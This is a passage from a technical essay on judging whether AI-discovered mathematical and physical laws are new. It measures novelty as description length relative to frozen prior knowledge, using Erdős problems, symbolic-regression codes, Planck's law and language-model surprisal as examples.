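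On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user of the site traced a solution to a paper Erdős had published in 1977. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price had more success in January with problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, looked for one and found none. The mathematician Terence Tao said that, to the best of his knowledge, the result was not in the literature, though he noted that similar results with similar proofs existed.

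*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a community wiki that suggest how often results wrongly look new at first. The wiki listed 57 results that AI systems had produced largely on their own and for which nobody had found comparable literature. For another 24, someone had found comparable literature afterwards. So about 30 percent of the results that had first looked new had a published counterpart, and that share can only rise as people keep checking the other 57. I would not assume the same rate for harder problems, which experts have followed closely for decades.

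A Google DeepMind team found it harder to check whether solutions were already in the literature than to verify the mathematics. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran a mathematics agent on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They ended with 13 correct solutions to the problems as intended. Five seemed new, although three of these solved only part of a problem. In another five cases the agent had identified a solution in the literature, and in the remaining three it had produced a solution that human auditors later found there. The number of apparently new solutions had once been nine, and it fell because earlier solutions were found in the literature, not because of errors in the proofs.

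They called the last three cases independent rediscoveries after scanning the agent's reasoning logs for signs of copying. But they acknowledged that the agent might have absorbed the solutions in training, which they called "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three, problem 397, is a variant of a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are common training material, so the agent could plausibly have recalled the solution even if its logs show no sign of copying.

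### How large a library to use

The candidates for public B differ in what they cover and in how easily someone else can check them.

| Candidate for B | Coverage | Can others check it? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One textbook | The settled core of one field | Yes, by reading it | Year of the edition, often well behind research |
| A formula list | Whatever its compiler included | Yes, by computer | Exact, if the list has versions |
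| All journals and preprints | Nearly everything written down | Only by searching, which can miss things | Known for each item |
| Unwritten expert knowledge | Folklore and results too minor to publish | Only by asking people | Usually none |

A claim that a law is new to science requires the third of these, because most published science would look new compared with a textbook. Unwritten knowledge is harder to account for. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found all the solutions that seemed new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but had not thought them worth publishing. Experts are therefore worth asking, but anyone can say afterwards that they always knew a result. A sensible rule is to count expert knowledge as part of B only where a dated document supports it, and to report the rest as a comment.

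Wider coverage shrinks the measured difference between new and known laws, because pointers get longer as the library grows. A pointer takes about 7 bits in a list of 161 formulas, 20 bits in a list of a million and 30 bits in a list of a billion. (Ten million papers with a hundred formulas each would make a billion.) A new formula that takes 45 bits to spell out is therefore 38 bits longer than a known one with the shortest list, but only 15 bits longer with the longest. With 35 trillion entries, the difference would disappear. For shorter laws, it disappears with a much smaller library. If a known law takes 25 bits to spell out, a 30-bit pointer doesn't shorten it, so it gets the same description length as a new law that takes 25 bits.

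The discount shrinks as the library grows because a larger library is more likely to contain a formula by chance. There are about 35 trillion strings of 45 bits, so a library of a billion 45-bit formulas would contain a randomly chosen string with a probability of about 1 in 35,000, or 2⁻¹⁵. For the list of 161, the probability is about 1 in 200 billion. Finding a formula in a short list is therefore much stronger evidence that the match is not a coincidence.

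A subject heading on the data can recover part of the discount. If both parties know that the table is about earthquakes, and one formula in a thousand concerns earthquakes, the pointer to one of the billion formulas shrinks from 30 bits to 20. The heading is then part of the prior knowledge B, and the assessor should declare it.

It is usually better to use the two libraries for different purposes. The assessor can code laws with a list short enough to publish, and search the whole literature to decide whether a law is known. The answer to that search is yes or no, and doesn't depend on the length of a pointer. If the search finds the law, the assessor adds it to the list and recomputes both the law's description length and the baseline.

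### What "known beforehand" can mean

Philosophers have long disagreed about the related question of whether evidence supports a theory less if people knew the evidence before they had the theory. In the usual definition of confirmation, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H relative to background information B (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Confirmation and Induction*). The dispute is over what belongs in B. Alan Musgrave's *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974) distinguished three answers, which Worrall's *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) sets out and criticizes.

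On the first view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) attributes to Karl Popper, background knowledge is everything scientists knew when someone proposed the theory. The standard objection is that astronomers already knew Mercury's orbit turns slowly in a way that Newton's theory did not explain, yet almost everyone counts this as strong support for general relativity.

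A code has the same difficulty if B contains the data, because the receiver already has the readings. The baseline is then close to zero bits, so no law can save any bits. Colin Howson proposes judging the evidence against what people would have known without it. Worrall doubts that anyone can make this coherent in general, but for a code it is simple enough to leave the table under test out of B and keep every published law, including those fitted to that table.

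Timing does matter for one purpose: judging how far to trust a prediction. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 come out as written. Intuitively, the second person's prediction of the last toss deserves far more trust. The first person's "theory" takes about as many bits to state as it saves. The second person fixed the sequence before there were any data, so it can serve as a code agreed in advance, and it saves 99 bits with no bits to subtract for stating it.

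Elie Zahar and Worrall developed the second view, that evidence does not support a theory if a scientist used it to build the theory. On this view, Mercury's orbit supports general relativity because Einstein did not build the theory from it. Musgrave objected that two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes, and the same evidence would then support it to different degrees. This dependence on the route seems wrong in an account of whether a theory is true, but a test for recall requires it, since two systems can output the same formula when only one of them remembered it.

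The assessor can judge whether a law is supported without knowing how it was found, because the bits needed to state the law already include those used to fit it to the data. Worrall's example of an ad hoc theory is the claim that God created the world in 4004 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. This theory can match any fossil record, but only by including a description of each fossil, which takes as many bits as it saves. Howson's example of legitimate fitting is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If 900 of 1,000 draws are black, stating the proportion takes about 5 bits and shortens the record from 1,000 bits to about 469, so the draws support the hypothesis even though they were also used to form it.

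Musgrave preferred a third view, in which the background is the theory's best current rival. On this view, general relativity gets credit for Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory gets wrong, but none for the precession of the equinoxes, which both theories predict. The baseline code works in the same way, with the laws in B as the rivals. Worrall objects that the precession supports both theories, and that Newton's theory can't have lost this support just because a rival appeared. I think he is right about support. He also accepts that it is legitimate to ask how much more support a theory has than its rival. Net saving measures this extra support, so a known law with a net saving of zero may still be as well supported as any law in science.

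### Freezing B

The assessor should fix the prior knowledge B before the system runs, because someone who chooses it after seeing the result can make almost any law look new.

1. Set a date for public science, normally the day before the run, and another for the system's own knowledge. Record versions as well as titles, since the two versions of the gradient descent paper would have given different answers. Lists of open problems also need a date. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. The models they tested solved only two, yet *FrontierMath Erdős* counts 63 as still open, so three others had dropped off the list in the meantime.

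2. List the contents. For a textbook or formula list this means the full text, together with the notation and the code, since ready-made symbols carry knowledge too. Nobody can attach the whole literature, so the assessor should name the databases and state which kinds of document count. Problem 397 shows why the rule should cover contest papers. For the system, list the model version, training cut-off, memory, files and search tools.

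3. Keep a log of every search for the law, with the date, the searcher, the queries and the closest results. The searcher should restate the law in the vocabulary of other fields and look for more general results that contain it. Bubeck and colleagues call a published record of failed searches by language models a "soft certificate" that no solution is in the literature. Outside experts should see the result before any announcement. If an older source turns up later, the law was in B all along and the assessor has to recompute, so the law cost given public science is always an upper limit.

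4. Publish a fingerprint of the files. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the file gives a different string. If the assessor posts the string somewhere with a reliable date, anyone can later check that the files are the same. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, does something similar by linking statistics for October 17, 2026 to one exact version of the problem database, which a 40-character hash identifies. At that point it held 1,221 problems, 645 of them unresolved.

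The system's operator can use the same method to commit to a law, without revealing it, before new data arrive. This creates the dated record the law needs to count as a code agreed in advance.

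## Coding a law with a collection of known formulas

To compute a law's description length from a frozen list of known formulas, the assessor also needs a code that covers every formula a system might propose, including those not on the list. Most existing codes come from symbolic regression, the branch of machine learning that searches for formulas that fit data. The simplest uses only the symbols that appear in the list, while others also use how often each symbol occurs or which symbols occur together. These codes need a small addition to use the listed formulas themselves.

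### Counting symbols

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, draw each formula as a tree. Each operation sits at a node with one branch for each of its arguments, and the variables and numbers sit at the ends of the branches. Reading the tree from the top, left branch first, turns it into a list. The straight line θ₀x + θ₁ becomes

+, ×, θ₀, x, θ₁

where θ₀ and θ₁ are parameters that the sender fits to the data. Every operation has a fixed number of arguments, so the receiver can rebuild the tree without brackets and can tell when the formula is complete.

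If the list has k symbols of n different kinds, each symbol takes log₂ n bits and the whole formula takes k log₂ n. The straight line has five symbols of four kinds (all fitted parameters count as one kind), so it takes 10 bits. Bartlett and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The sender must also transmit the values of the fitted parameters. Rounding a parameter θ to a multiple of some step Δ lets the sender encode it in log₂(|θ|/Δ) bits, plus one bit for the sign. If the data determine θ with an uncertainty σ, rounding lengthens the description of the data by Δ²/(24σ²) nats on average, and the total description is shortest at Δ = √12 σ, or about 3.5σ. A parameter known to 1 percent therefore takes about 6 bits. For a whole number c that is part of the formula, such as an exponent, Bartlett and colleagues add log₂ c bits. They note that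 this is a lower limit, because a code that the receiver can decode needs slightly more.

Bartlett and colleagues count n separately for each formula, so the receiver would first have to learn which kinds of symbol the formula uses, and they acknowledge that this takes extra bits. For an assessor who adopts this code, it is cleaner to fix one alphabet for all candidates before seeing any of them.

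The code is also wasteful, because it assigns codewords to lists of symbols that are not formulas (such as θ₀, +, x) and to different ways of writing the same formula. With an alphabet of eight symbols, a formula of ten symbols takes 30 bits. Bartlett and colleagues generated every formula of up to ten symbols from such an alphabet and found only 134,234 different ones, which can be numbered with about 17 bits each.

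A more serious weakness for measuring novelty is that every arrangement of symbols counts as equally likely. The formula θ₀xˣ has the list ×, θ₀, pow, x, x, where pow means "to the power of". Like the straight line, it has five symbols of four kinds and so takes 10 bits, even though straight lines are common in science and xˣ rarely appears.

### Counting how often each symbol occurs

The obvious improvement is to give common symbols shorter codewords. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, use the prior probability

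p(m) = exp[−Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

for a formula m. Here nₒ is the number of times operation o occurs in m, and the sum runs over all operations. The values of α and β come from a collection of real formulas. They are chosen so that formulas drawn from the prior contain each operation as often as the collection does, with the same variation from formula to formula. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), the original collection had 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia pages on equations named after people.

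Encoding the law takes −log₂ p(m) bits, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an operation already occurs n times in a formula, one more occurrence adds α + β(2n + 1) nats, so if β is positive, each repetition takes more bits than the one before. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that this choice of prior is "in a sense" arbitrary, but point out that its assumptions are all explicit. An assessor needs explicit assumptions because other people have to be able to check B.

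A simpler version gives each symbol one fixed probability. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud et al., 2026) lists such probabilities, using operator frequencies from a catalogue of theories about the early universe. The table converts most of these frequencies into bits.

| Symbol | Share of all symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | 28.8% | 1.8 |
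| Constant | 18.9% | 2.4 |
| × | 17.7% | 2.5 |
| ÷ | 13.3% | 2.9 |
| − | 4.8% | 4.4 |
| + | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| Square | 3.7% | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Square root | 2.0% | 5.7 |
| Logarithm | 1.3% | 6.2 |
| Cosine | 0.7% | 7.1 |
| Sine | 0.5% | 7.7 |

A multiplication takes 2.5 bits and a sine takes 7.7, so a fairly long formula can take few bits if its symbols are common. But the code ignores how the symbols are arranged. The formulas sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same five symbols, so both take about 23 bits (before specifying which variable is which), even though physicists routinely add sines and almost never take the sine of a sine.

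### Learning which symbols go together

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, use this pair of formulas to argue for a code that takes account of neighbouring symbols. They borrow the n-gram from language processing, where it predicts each word from the few words before it. In a formula, the context is the symbols above a node in the tree. The probability of the formula is the product, over all groups of nodes that share a parent, of

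P(the nodes in the group | the symbols above them)

and −log₂ of that product is the law cost. With n = 1 there is no context, so only the frequencies matter. With n = 2 the context is the parent, and with n = 3 it also includes the grandparent. Bartlett and colleagues found that going from 1 to 2 changed the probabilities of many formulas a great deal and that going from 2 to 3 changed them less, so they settled on 2.

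The code was trained on 161 equations: 100 from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, 20 "bonus" equations from other physics textbooks, and 41 from Wikipedia pages on equations named after people.

A list this short is bound to lack many reasonable combinations, and a code that gave them zero probability could not transmit a formula containing one. The Katz back-off rule avoids this by giving each combination in the corpus slightly less probability than its observed share. It then "backs off" to a shorter context to distribute the leftover probability among the unseen combinations.

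Suppose the corpus has 20 sines, 12 of them directly above a multiplication and none directly above another sine. If the rule reduces every observed share by a tenth, a multiplication below a sine has probability 0.9 × 12/20 = 0.54 and takes 0.9 bits. The remaining tenth is divided among the symbols that never occur directly below a sine, in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. If those symbols make up 20 percent of the corpus and sines alone make up 2 percent, a sine below a sine has probability 0.1 × 2/20 = 0.01 and takes 6.6 bits. The nested sine can still be coded, but it takes many more bits than the sum of sines.

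Bartlett and colleagues first tried the corpus code on five standard test functions with a lot of noise added. The plain symbol count usually recovered the true function more reliably than the corpus code. For √x, the corpus code often ranked the true function third, frequently with xᶿ second, probably because general powers are more common in the corpus than square roots. The corpus code did better on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a curve with many scientific uses, as one would expect from a code that favours formulas resembling those in its corpus.

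### The supernova test

They then turned to a real problem, the expansion of the universe. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out, so their apparent brightness gives their distance. The stretching of their light gives the redshift z. From 1,590 of these supernovae one can look for a formula that relates H², the square of the expansion rate, to x = 1 + z. Standard cosmology predicts the simplest form of the Friedmann equation,

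H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³

where the constant stands for dark energy and the cubic term for matter, which thins out as space expands.

In their earlier search, Bartlett and colleagues had ranked every formula of up to ten symbols by description length, using the symbol count. The formula θ₀xˣ ranked first. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports that its description was 4.91 nats (7.1 bits) shorter than that of the Friedmann form, and that 36 formulas ranked above the Friedmann form.

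The formula xˣ and the Friedmann form fit the data about equally well, so the one with fewer symbols and parameters ranks higher. Near z = 0, xˣ is 1 + z + z² plus smaller terms, and the Friedmann form gives the same three terms if matter makes up a third of the total, which is close to the accepted value. They first differ in the z³ term.

Bartlett and colleagues then replaced the symbol count with the corpus code and left the rest of the description length unchanged. The table lists the four best formulas under each code and how many bits longer each one's description is than the best formula's.

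| Rank | Symbol count | Corpus code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀xˣ | x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ |
| 2 | \|θ₀\| to the power x^θ₁ (1.1) | (2x² + 1/x)/θ₀ (2.0) |
| 3 | θ₀\|θ₁\|⁻ˣ (1.2) | (x² + 2x)/θ₀ (2.4) |
| 4 | θ₀ times x to the power x^θ₁ (1.3) | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (2.5) |

The powers of x with x in the exponent no longer appear, and the Friedmann form now ranks fourth. It isn't one of the 161 equations, so it ranks higher under this code only because its structure resembles theirs. By this test, a corpus of known physics can help a search find laws that aren't in the corpus.

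The other three formulas are a reason for caution. The winner multiplies out to (2x² + 1)/θ₀, which is tidier than xˣ but still not the standard law. When Bartlett and colleagues also changed how the parameters were treated, the top formula became |θ₀| to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x), which they call "somewhat unappealing". One explanation they offer is the back-off rule's known weakness of giving a high probability to any unseen combination of two familiar pieces.

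The code lengths also reflect habits in the corpus that have nothing to do with nature. The code for the winning formula divided by θ₀ is 0.41 nats (0.6 bits) shorter than the code for the same formula multiplied by θ₀, although the two are the same law when the sender is free to fit θ₀. Bartlett and colleagues note that a different corpus could reverse the order. The difference hardly matters for a law that takes 40 bits to code, but an assessor should not read anything into differences of this size.

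The choice of corpus matters most when data are scarce. Desmond describes a search for the energy function behind inflation, a burst of rapid expansion thought to have happened just after the Big Bang. Astronomers effectively have only three data points for testing such functions. Using the symbol count, the search selected exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has only six symbols. Using the corpus code, trained on a catalogue of published inflation theories, it selected θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) from one alphabet and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) from another. With so few data, the preference for these two functions comes almost entirely from the catalogue.

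### Pointers for the laws on the list

An n-gram code gives shorter descriptions to formulas that resemble known ones, but it can't identify a formula as known. Any two formulas in the corpus that each contain an exponential can be turned into two hybrids by swapping the exponentials and everything below them. The hybrids may be nonsense, but with n = 2 they together take exactly as many bits as the two originals, because every symbol still has the same parent and siblings as before.

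Boussif and colleagues asked their system to recover a formula from the Feynman collection for the charge density of a moving object in special relativity, ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²). Its best answer was ρ₀/cos(v/c), which is false but agrees closely with the true formula when v is much smaller than c. With the frequencies in the table above, the true formula takes about 28 bits in its shortest form and the false one about 18. The true formula therefore started with a 10-bit disadvantage, even though it is standard textbook physics and the false one is not.

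The remedy is to put a one-bit flag in front of every law. A 0 means that a pointer to the list follows, and a 1 means that a formula follows in one of the codes above. The costs are

listed formula: 1 + log₂ N bits

new formula: 1 + L(H) bits

where N is the number of formulas on the list and L(H) is the length of H in the chosen formula code. In terms of probability, half goes to the list, in equal shares, and the other half goes to formulas written out in full. With the 161 equations as the list, the two candidates change places.

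| Formula | Frequency code alone | With flag and pointer |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²), on the list | 28 | 8 |
| ρ₀/cos(v/c), not on the list | 18 | 19 |

The flag adds at most one bit to a new formula and saves 20 bits on this known one. If the list were the 4,080 Wikipedia expressions, a known formula would take 13 bits instead of 8.

The flag's two values can have different lengths. An assessor who expects only one law in sixteen to be new could use 4 bits to announce a new formula and about 0.1 bits to announce a listed one. Compared with an even flag, this would add 3 bits to the description of every new law regardless of the law's content, so an even flag is the better default. For known and new formulas alike, the sender also has to specify which data column corresponds to which variable. Three variables can be matched to three columns in six ways, so this takes 2.6 bits.

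The pointer works only if the assessor notices that the proposed formula is on the list. If a system has rearranged the algebra, the law will look new until somebody simplifies it.

### Planck's law as an edit of Wien's law

Many new laws are small changes to old ones, and a code that can only pick a formula from the list or write one out from scratch overstates their novelty. A third flag value can indicate that the sender will pick a listed formula and then describe a change to it. The three flag values could be coded as 0, 10 and 11.

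*Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) proposes a similar measure for AI agents. It scores a new situation by how much the agent has to edit its existing model of the world. This score is a practical stand-in for the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the new model given the old one. For formulas, symbolic regression already has a suitable set of edits. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) describes the Bayesian machine scientist, a program that moves from one candidate formula to the next by changing an operation or variable, adding a term, or replacing a block of the formula's expression tree.

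Planck's radiation law of 1900 makes a good test. It gives the intensity of the radiation from a hot black body at frequency ν and temperature T as

aν³/(e^(bν/T) − 1)

with two constants a and b that Planck fitted to measurements. Physicists already had Wien's law, which we can write as aν³/e^(bν/T). The two formulas differ only by the "− 1".

As a list of symbols, Planck's law is

÷, ×, a, pow, ν, 3, −, exp, ÷, ×, b, ν, T, 1

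The formula has 14 symbols of nine kinds: frequency, temperature, fitted parameter, whole number, −, ×, ÷, pow and exp. Coding it from scratch takes 14 × log₂ 9, or about 44 bits. This excludes the flag, the values of a and b, and the bits that identify the whole numbers as 3 and 1.

By the same convention, a sender who starts from Wien's law, which has 12 symbols, has to send three things:

- the place in the tree where the new operation goes, one of 12 (3.6 bits);
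- the new operation, − (3.2 bits);
- its second argument, a whole number (3.2 bits).

The edit takes about 10 bits, plus another 1.6 bits to name the type of edit if the code allows three types. The code also needs a pointer to Wien's law, which would take another 10 bits if the physics of early October 1900 filled a handbook with 1,000 formulas. The table includes a second alphabet, with sixteen kinds of symbol, to show how much the bit counts depend on the choice of alphabet.

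| Way of stating Planck's law | Nine kinds | Sixteen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol by symbol | 44 | 56 |
| Pointer to Wien's law plus the edit | 20 | 22 |
| Pointer alone, once Planck's law is on the list | 10 | 10 |

Coding the law from scratch takes 12 more bits with the larger alphabet, but coding it as an edit of a known formula takes less than 2 more, because the edit contains only two new symbols. The length of the edit is therefore the more stable measure when the list contains a similar formula.

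The number of bits needed for the edit depends on how the related formula is written in the list. Most books print Wien's law as a product, aν³e^(−bν/T). If the list uses that form, the sender must also change a multiplication into a division, which takes another 7 bits unless the code treats the two forms as one formula. For this reason, the bit count is an upper limit on the shortest description length, like every other description length that we can compute.

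A great discovery can be very close to a formula people already knew. Planck's law, from which quantum physics grew, takes only ten bits to code given Wien's law. Adding one operation and one argument to Wien's law in this alphabet gives only 192 well-formed results (12 places, four two-argument operations and four kinds of symbol for the second argument), and a computer could fit them all to the measurements in a moment.

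### Was Planck's step compression at all?

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that compression is the wrong way to describe what Planck did. In their account, classical physics led to the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which predicts that a hot body gives off infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this result by postulating that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where h is a new constant. "There was no dataset to compress", they write, because nobody had yet made the observations that would point to such units. More generally, a rule improves its compression score by fitting the data in hand, not by avoiding a contradiction with measurements that nobody has made yet.

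There was, however, a dataset for Planck's formula. By October 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum in Berlin had measured black-body radiation at wavelengths of up to about 51 micrometres. At these long wavelengths the intensity rose almost linearly with temperature, whereas Wien's law predicts that it levels off. With modern values of the constants, Planck's law gives a 7.5-fold increase at 51 micrometres between 300 and 1,500 kelvin, and Wien's law gives a 2.1-fold increase. Planck presented his formula that same month. The full Rayleigh–Jeans law dates only from 1905, and it fails at short wavelengths, whereas Rubens and Kurlbaum had measured the failure of Wien's law at long ones.

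By a rough calculation, Planck's law would have produced a net saving after four long-wavelength readings. If each reading is accurate to 5 percent and Wien's law typically misses by 50 percent even with its constants refitted, Planck's law saves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per reading. The baseline code already includes a pointer to Wien's law and two fitted constants, so the saving only has to cover the 10-bit edit and a slightly longer flag.

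A fair baseline should also include the formula Lord Rayleigh proposed in June 1900, which is more accurate than Wien's at long wavelengths. Rayleigh's formula gives a 10.6-fold increase over the same range, so including it would have reduced the saving per reading but not removed it.

The result depends on the range of the data. In another of Boussif and colleagues' tests, the true formula was Planck's expression for the average energy of an oscillator, which has the same "− 1" in the denominator. The prior strongly favoured the much shorter classical formula kT (a constant times the temperature), which fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.99. On data like those, Planck's formula would not have shortened the description of the data enough to make up for its own length.

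Balani and Panda themselves accept that Planck's formula was already enough to fit the existing data. Desmond cites the blackbody function as the most notable example of a law found by fitting data, and Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, group the early formula with Kepler's laws as mathematics that fitted the data without principles to explain it. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the formula of October 1900.

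It is much stronger against the postulate, which Planck introduced that December to derive the formula. Once the formula is in B, adding E = hν takes extra bits without shortening the description of the spectrum, so its net saving on those measurements is negative. The postulate had one early benefit outside the spectrum, since the derivation let Planck calculate the charge of the electron from the two radiation constants. The large savings came later, with the developments Balani and Panda list: Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect in 1905, Bohr's model of the atom in 1913 and Compton's scattering experiments in 1923.

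An assessor using the measure in December 1900 would have given the postulate a poor score and had no sign that it mattered more than the formula. Balani and Panda are right about that. But the postulate's later successes are savings too, on data that did not yet exist. Shalyt and colleagues suggest judging a discovery by whether it compressed more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful structure, and by 1923 the postulate easily met that standard. An assessor should therefore report a net saving with its date and the data it covers, and recompute it when new kinds of measurement arrive.

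Coding Planck's postulate as the formula hν leaves out its new idea. The formula has three symbols (×, h and ν) and takes about 10 bits, but it expresses only the product of a constant and a frequency. The new idea was that an oscillator can gain or lose energy only in whole multiples of hν. Planck needed a sentence to state this, and none of the codes in this section can measure the length of a sentence.

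## Coding a law with a language model

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can be used to measure the description length of a sentence as easily as that of a formula. The model splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the text gives the probability of the whole text, and −log₂ of that probability is the text's surprisal in bits. If the sender and receiver have the same model, the sender can use arithmetic coding to encode the text as a message at most about 2 bits longer than its surprisal.

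In a small example from *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, Wang (2024) trained a model on English Wikipedia and gave it about 500 tokens on quantum physics. The text broke off after the word "at" in a proposal to use photonic crystals. Coding the next word took 2.58 bits for "low", as in "low temperature", and 4.42 bits for "room". Physicists usually observe quantum entanglement at low temperatures, so here the less probable word also makes the more novel claim.

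If a formula follows a description of a scientific problem, its surprisal under a language model is the description length of the law, L(H|B), where B consists of the model and the problem description. *DrSR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that searches for equations with language models, treats the model's probability of an equation as a Bayesian prior. An assessor can use the surprisal directly to calculate the net saving.

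The model itself has to count as prior knowledge, because eight billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits, more bits than any law could save. Such a B reflects far more science than a code trained on a few hundred formulas, and it can give a shorter description to a law that resembles known ones or appears in rearranged form. However, nobody can list what it contains. An assessor can publish a fingerprint of the model file, but that doesn't show whether a particular formula was in the training text.

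### From a formula to a number of bits

The assessor should write the prompt before seeing the law. The prompt should name the variables and the quantity to predict but leave out the measurements, because the receiver of a two-part code decodes the law before the data. The main danger is that the prompt will contain hints about the law. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the formula of a material with given properties. With 16 attempts per material, the model found the recorded formula in 27.8 percent of cases. When they added half of the reasoning written by another model that had seen the answer, the success rate rose to 56.4 percent. With all of that reasoning, it rose to 97.3 percent.

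Even when the prompt contains no hints, its wording can change the code length by several bits. A good remedy is to fix, say, eight prompts in advance and average the eight probabilities that the model assigns to the formula. The average is at least one eighth of the largest probability, so the code is at most 3 bits longer than with the best prompt, and nobody has to choose a prompt afterwards.

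The notation must also be fixed, whether it is LaTeX, a programming language or plain words. The text must end with an end-of-formula marker, whose surprisal counts toward the description length. Without the marker, the receiver can't tell whether F = ma is complete or the beginning of a longer formula.

One law has many spellings, and a receiver who wants only the law doesn't care which of them arrives. The probability of the law is therefore the sum over all of them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning in this way:

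P(meaning | prompt) = Σ p(text | prompt), over all texts with that meaning

One can estimate the total probability of a law's spellings by drawing many answers from the model and counting how many have the same meaning as the law. This works for common answers, but a law of 20 bits turns up only about once in a million draws. For rare laws it is better to list the likely spellings and add their probabilities directly. Leaving out a spelling lowers the total and lengthens the code, so the result is still an upper limit on the code length. Eight equally probable spellings shorten the code by 3 bits compared with one. A sentence such as Planck's postulate may have thousands of paraphrases, and a thousand equally probable ones would shorten its code by about 10 bits.

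A string can be split into tokens in several ways. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that summing the probability over all these splits is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. But in the cases tested, the standard split seemed to account for nearly all of the probability.

A language model may encode the digits of the gravitational constant in almost no bits, which is right if the constant is in B. But the digits of a newly fitted coefficient depend on the data, so the formula should contain a placeholder and the assessor should add the bits for the coefficient's value separately. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) uses log₂(range/precision) bits for every constant. For values up to 1,000 in steps of 0.001, that is about 20 bits. The fairer ½ log₂ N rule gives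 about 4 bits for N = 200 readings.

That system also uses the language model only to propose equations and selects among them with a separate, fixed code. An assessor needs a similar separation, because coding a law with the model that proposed it gives the law's length relative to that system's own knowledge. Measuring its length relative to public science requires another model or a list of formulas.

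### Base models and chat models

Developers first train a base model to predict text, and then usually train it further to give answers that people prefer, which changes its probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions to see whether they were calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. Base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models and base models that wrote out their reasoning first were not. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 before and after chat training and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.

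Chat training can make a law look more novel without adding any physics. Suppose a base model gives its most probable formula a probability of 1/2 and a rival 1/16, so the rival takes 4 bits to encode. If chat training changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 1/1,024, the rival takes 10 bits, 6 more than before. A chat model's confidence may also depend on who seems to be speaking. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from the user.

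A base model is therefore the better choice. The assessor should use its raw probabilities, without the common settings that discard unlikely tokens, because those settings give a discarded token a probability of zero, and any law containing it would have an infinite code length. The formula should directly follow the prompt. If the model first writes a page of reasoning that ends in the formula, repeating the formula takes almost no bits, but that count leaves out the many bits in the page. These steps don't make the code lengths exact. Nakkiran and colleagues tested each model's most probable answers to quiz and arithmetic questions, and good calibration on those answers doesn't establish that a formula with a probability of one in 100,000 has the right code length.

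### Planck's law, token by token

The table shows how two imaginary language models would code Planck's law, aν³/(e^(bν/T) − 1), after a prompt that asks for the intensity of black-body radiation at frequency ν and temperature T. One model was trained on modern textbooks, and the other on text that stops just before October 1900, when Planck presented the formula. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each row combines several tokens to keep the table short.

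| Part of the formula | Modern model | Bits | Older model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aν³ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| /( | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| e^(bν/T) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| − 1 | 15/16 | 0.1 | 1/256 | 8 |
| ) and end of formula | 15/16 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 3.2 | | 17 |

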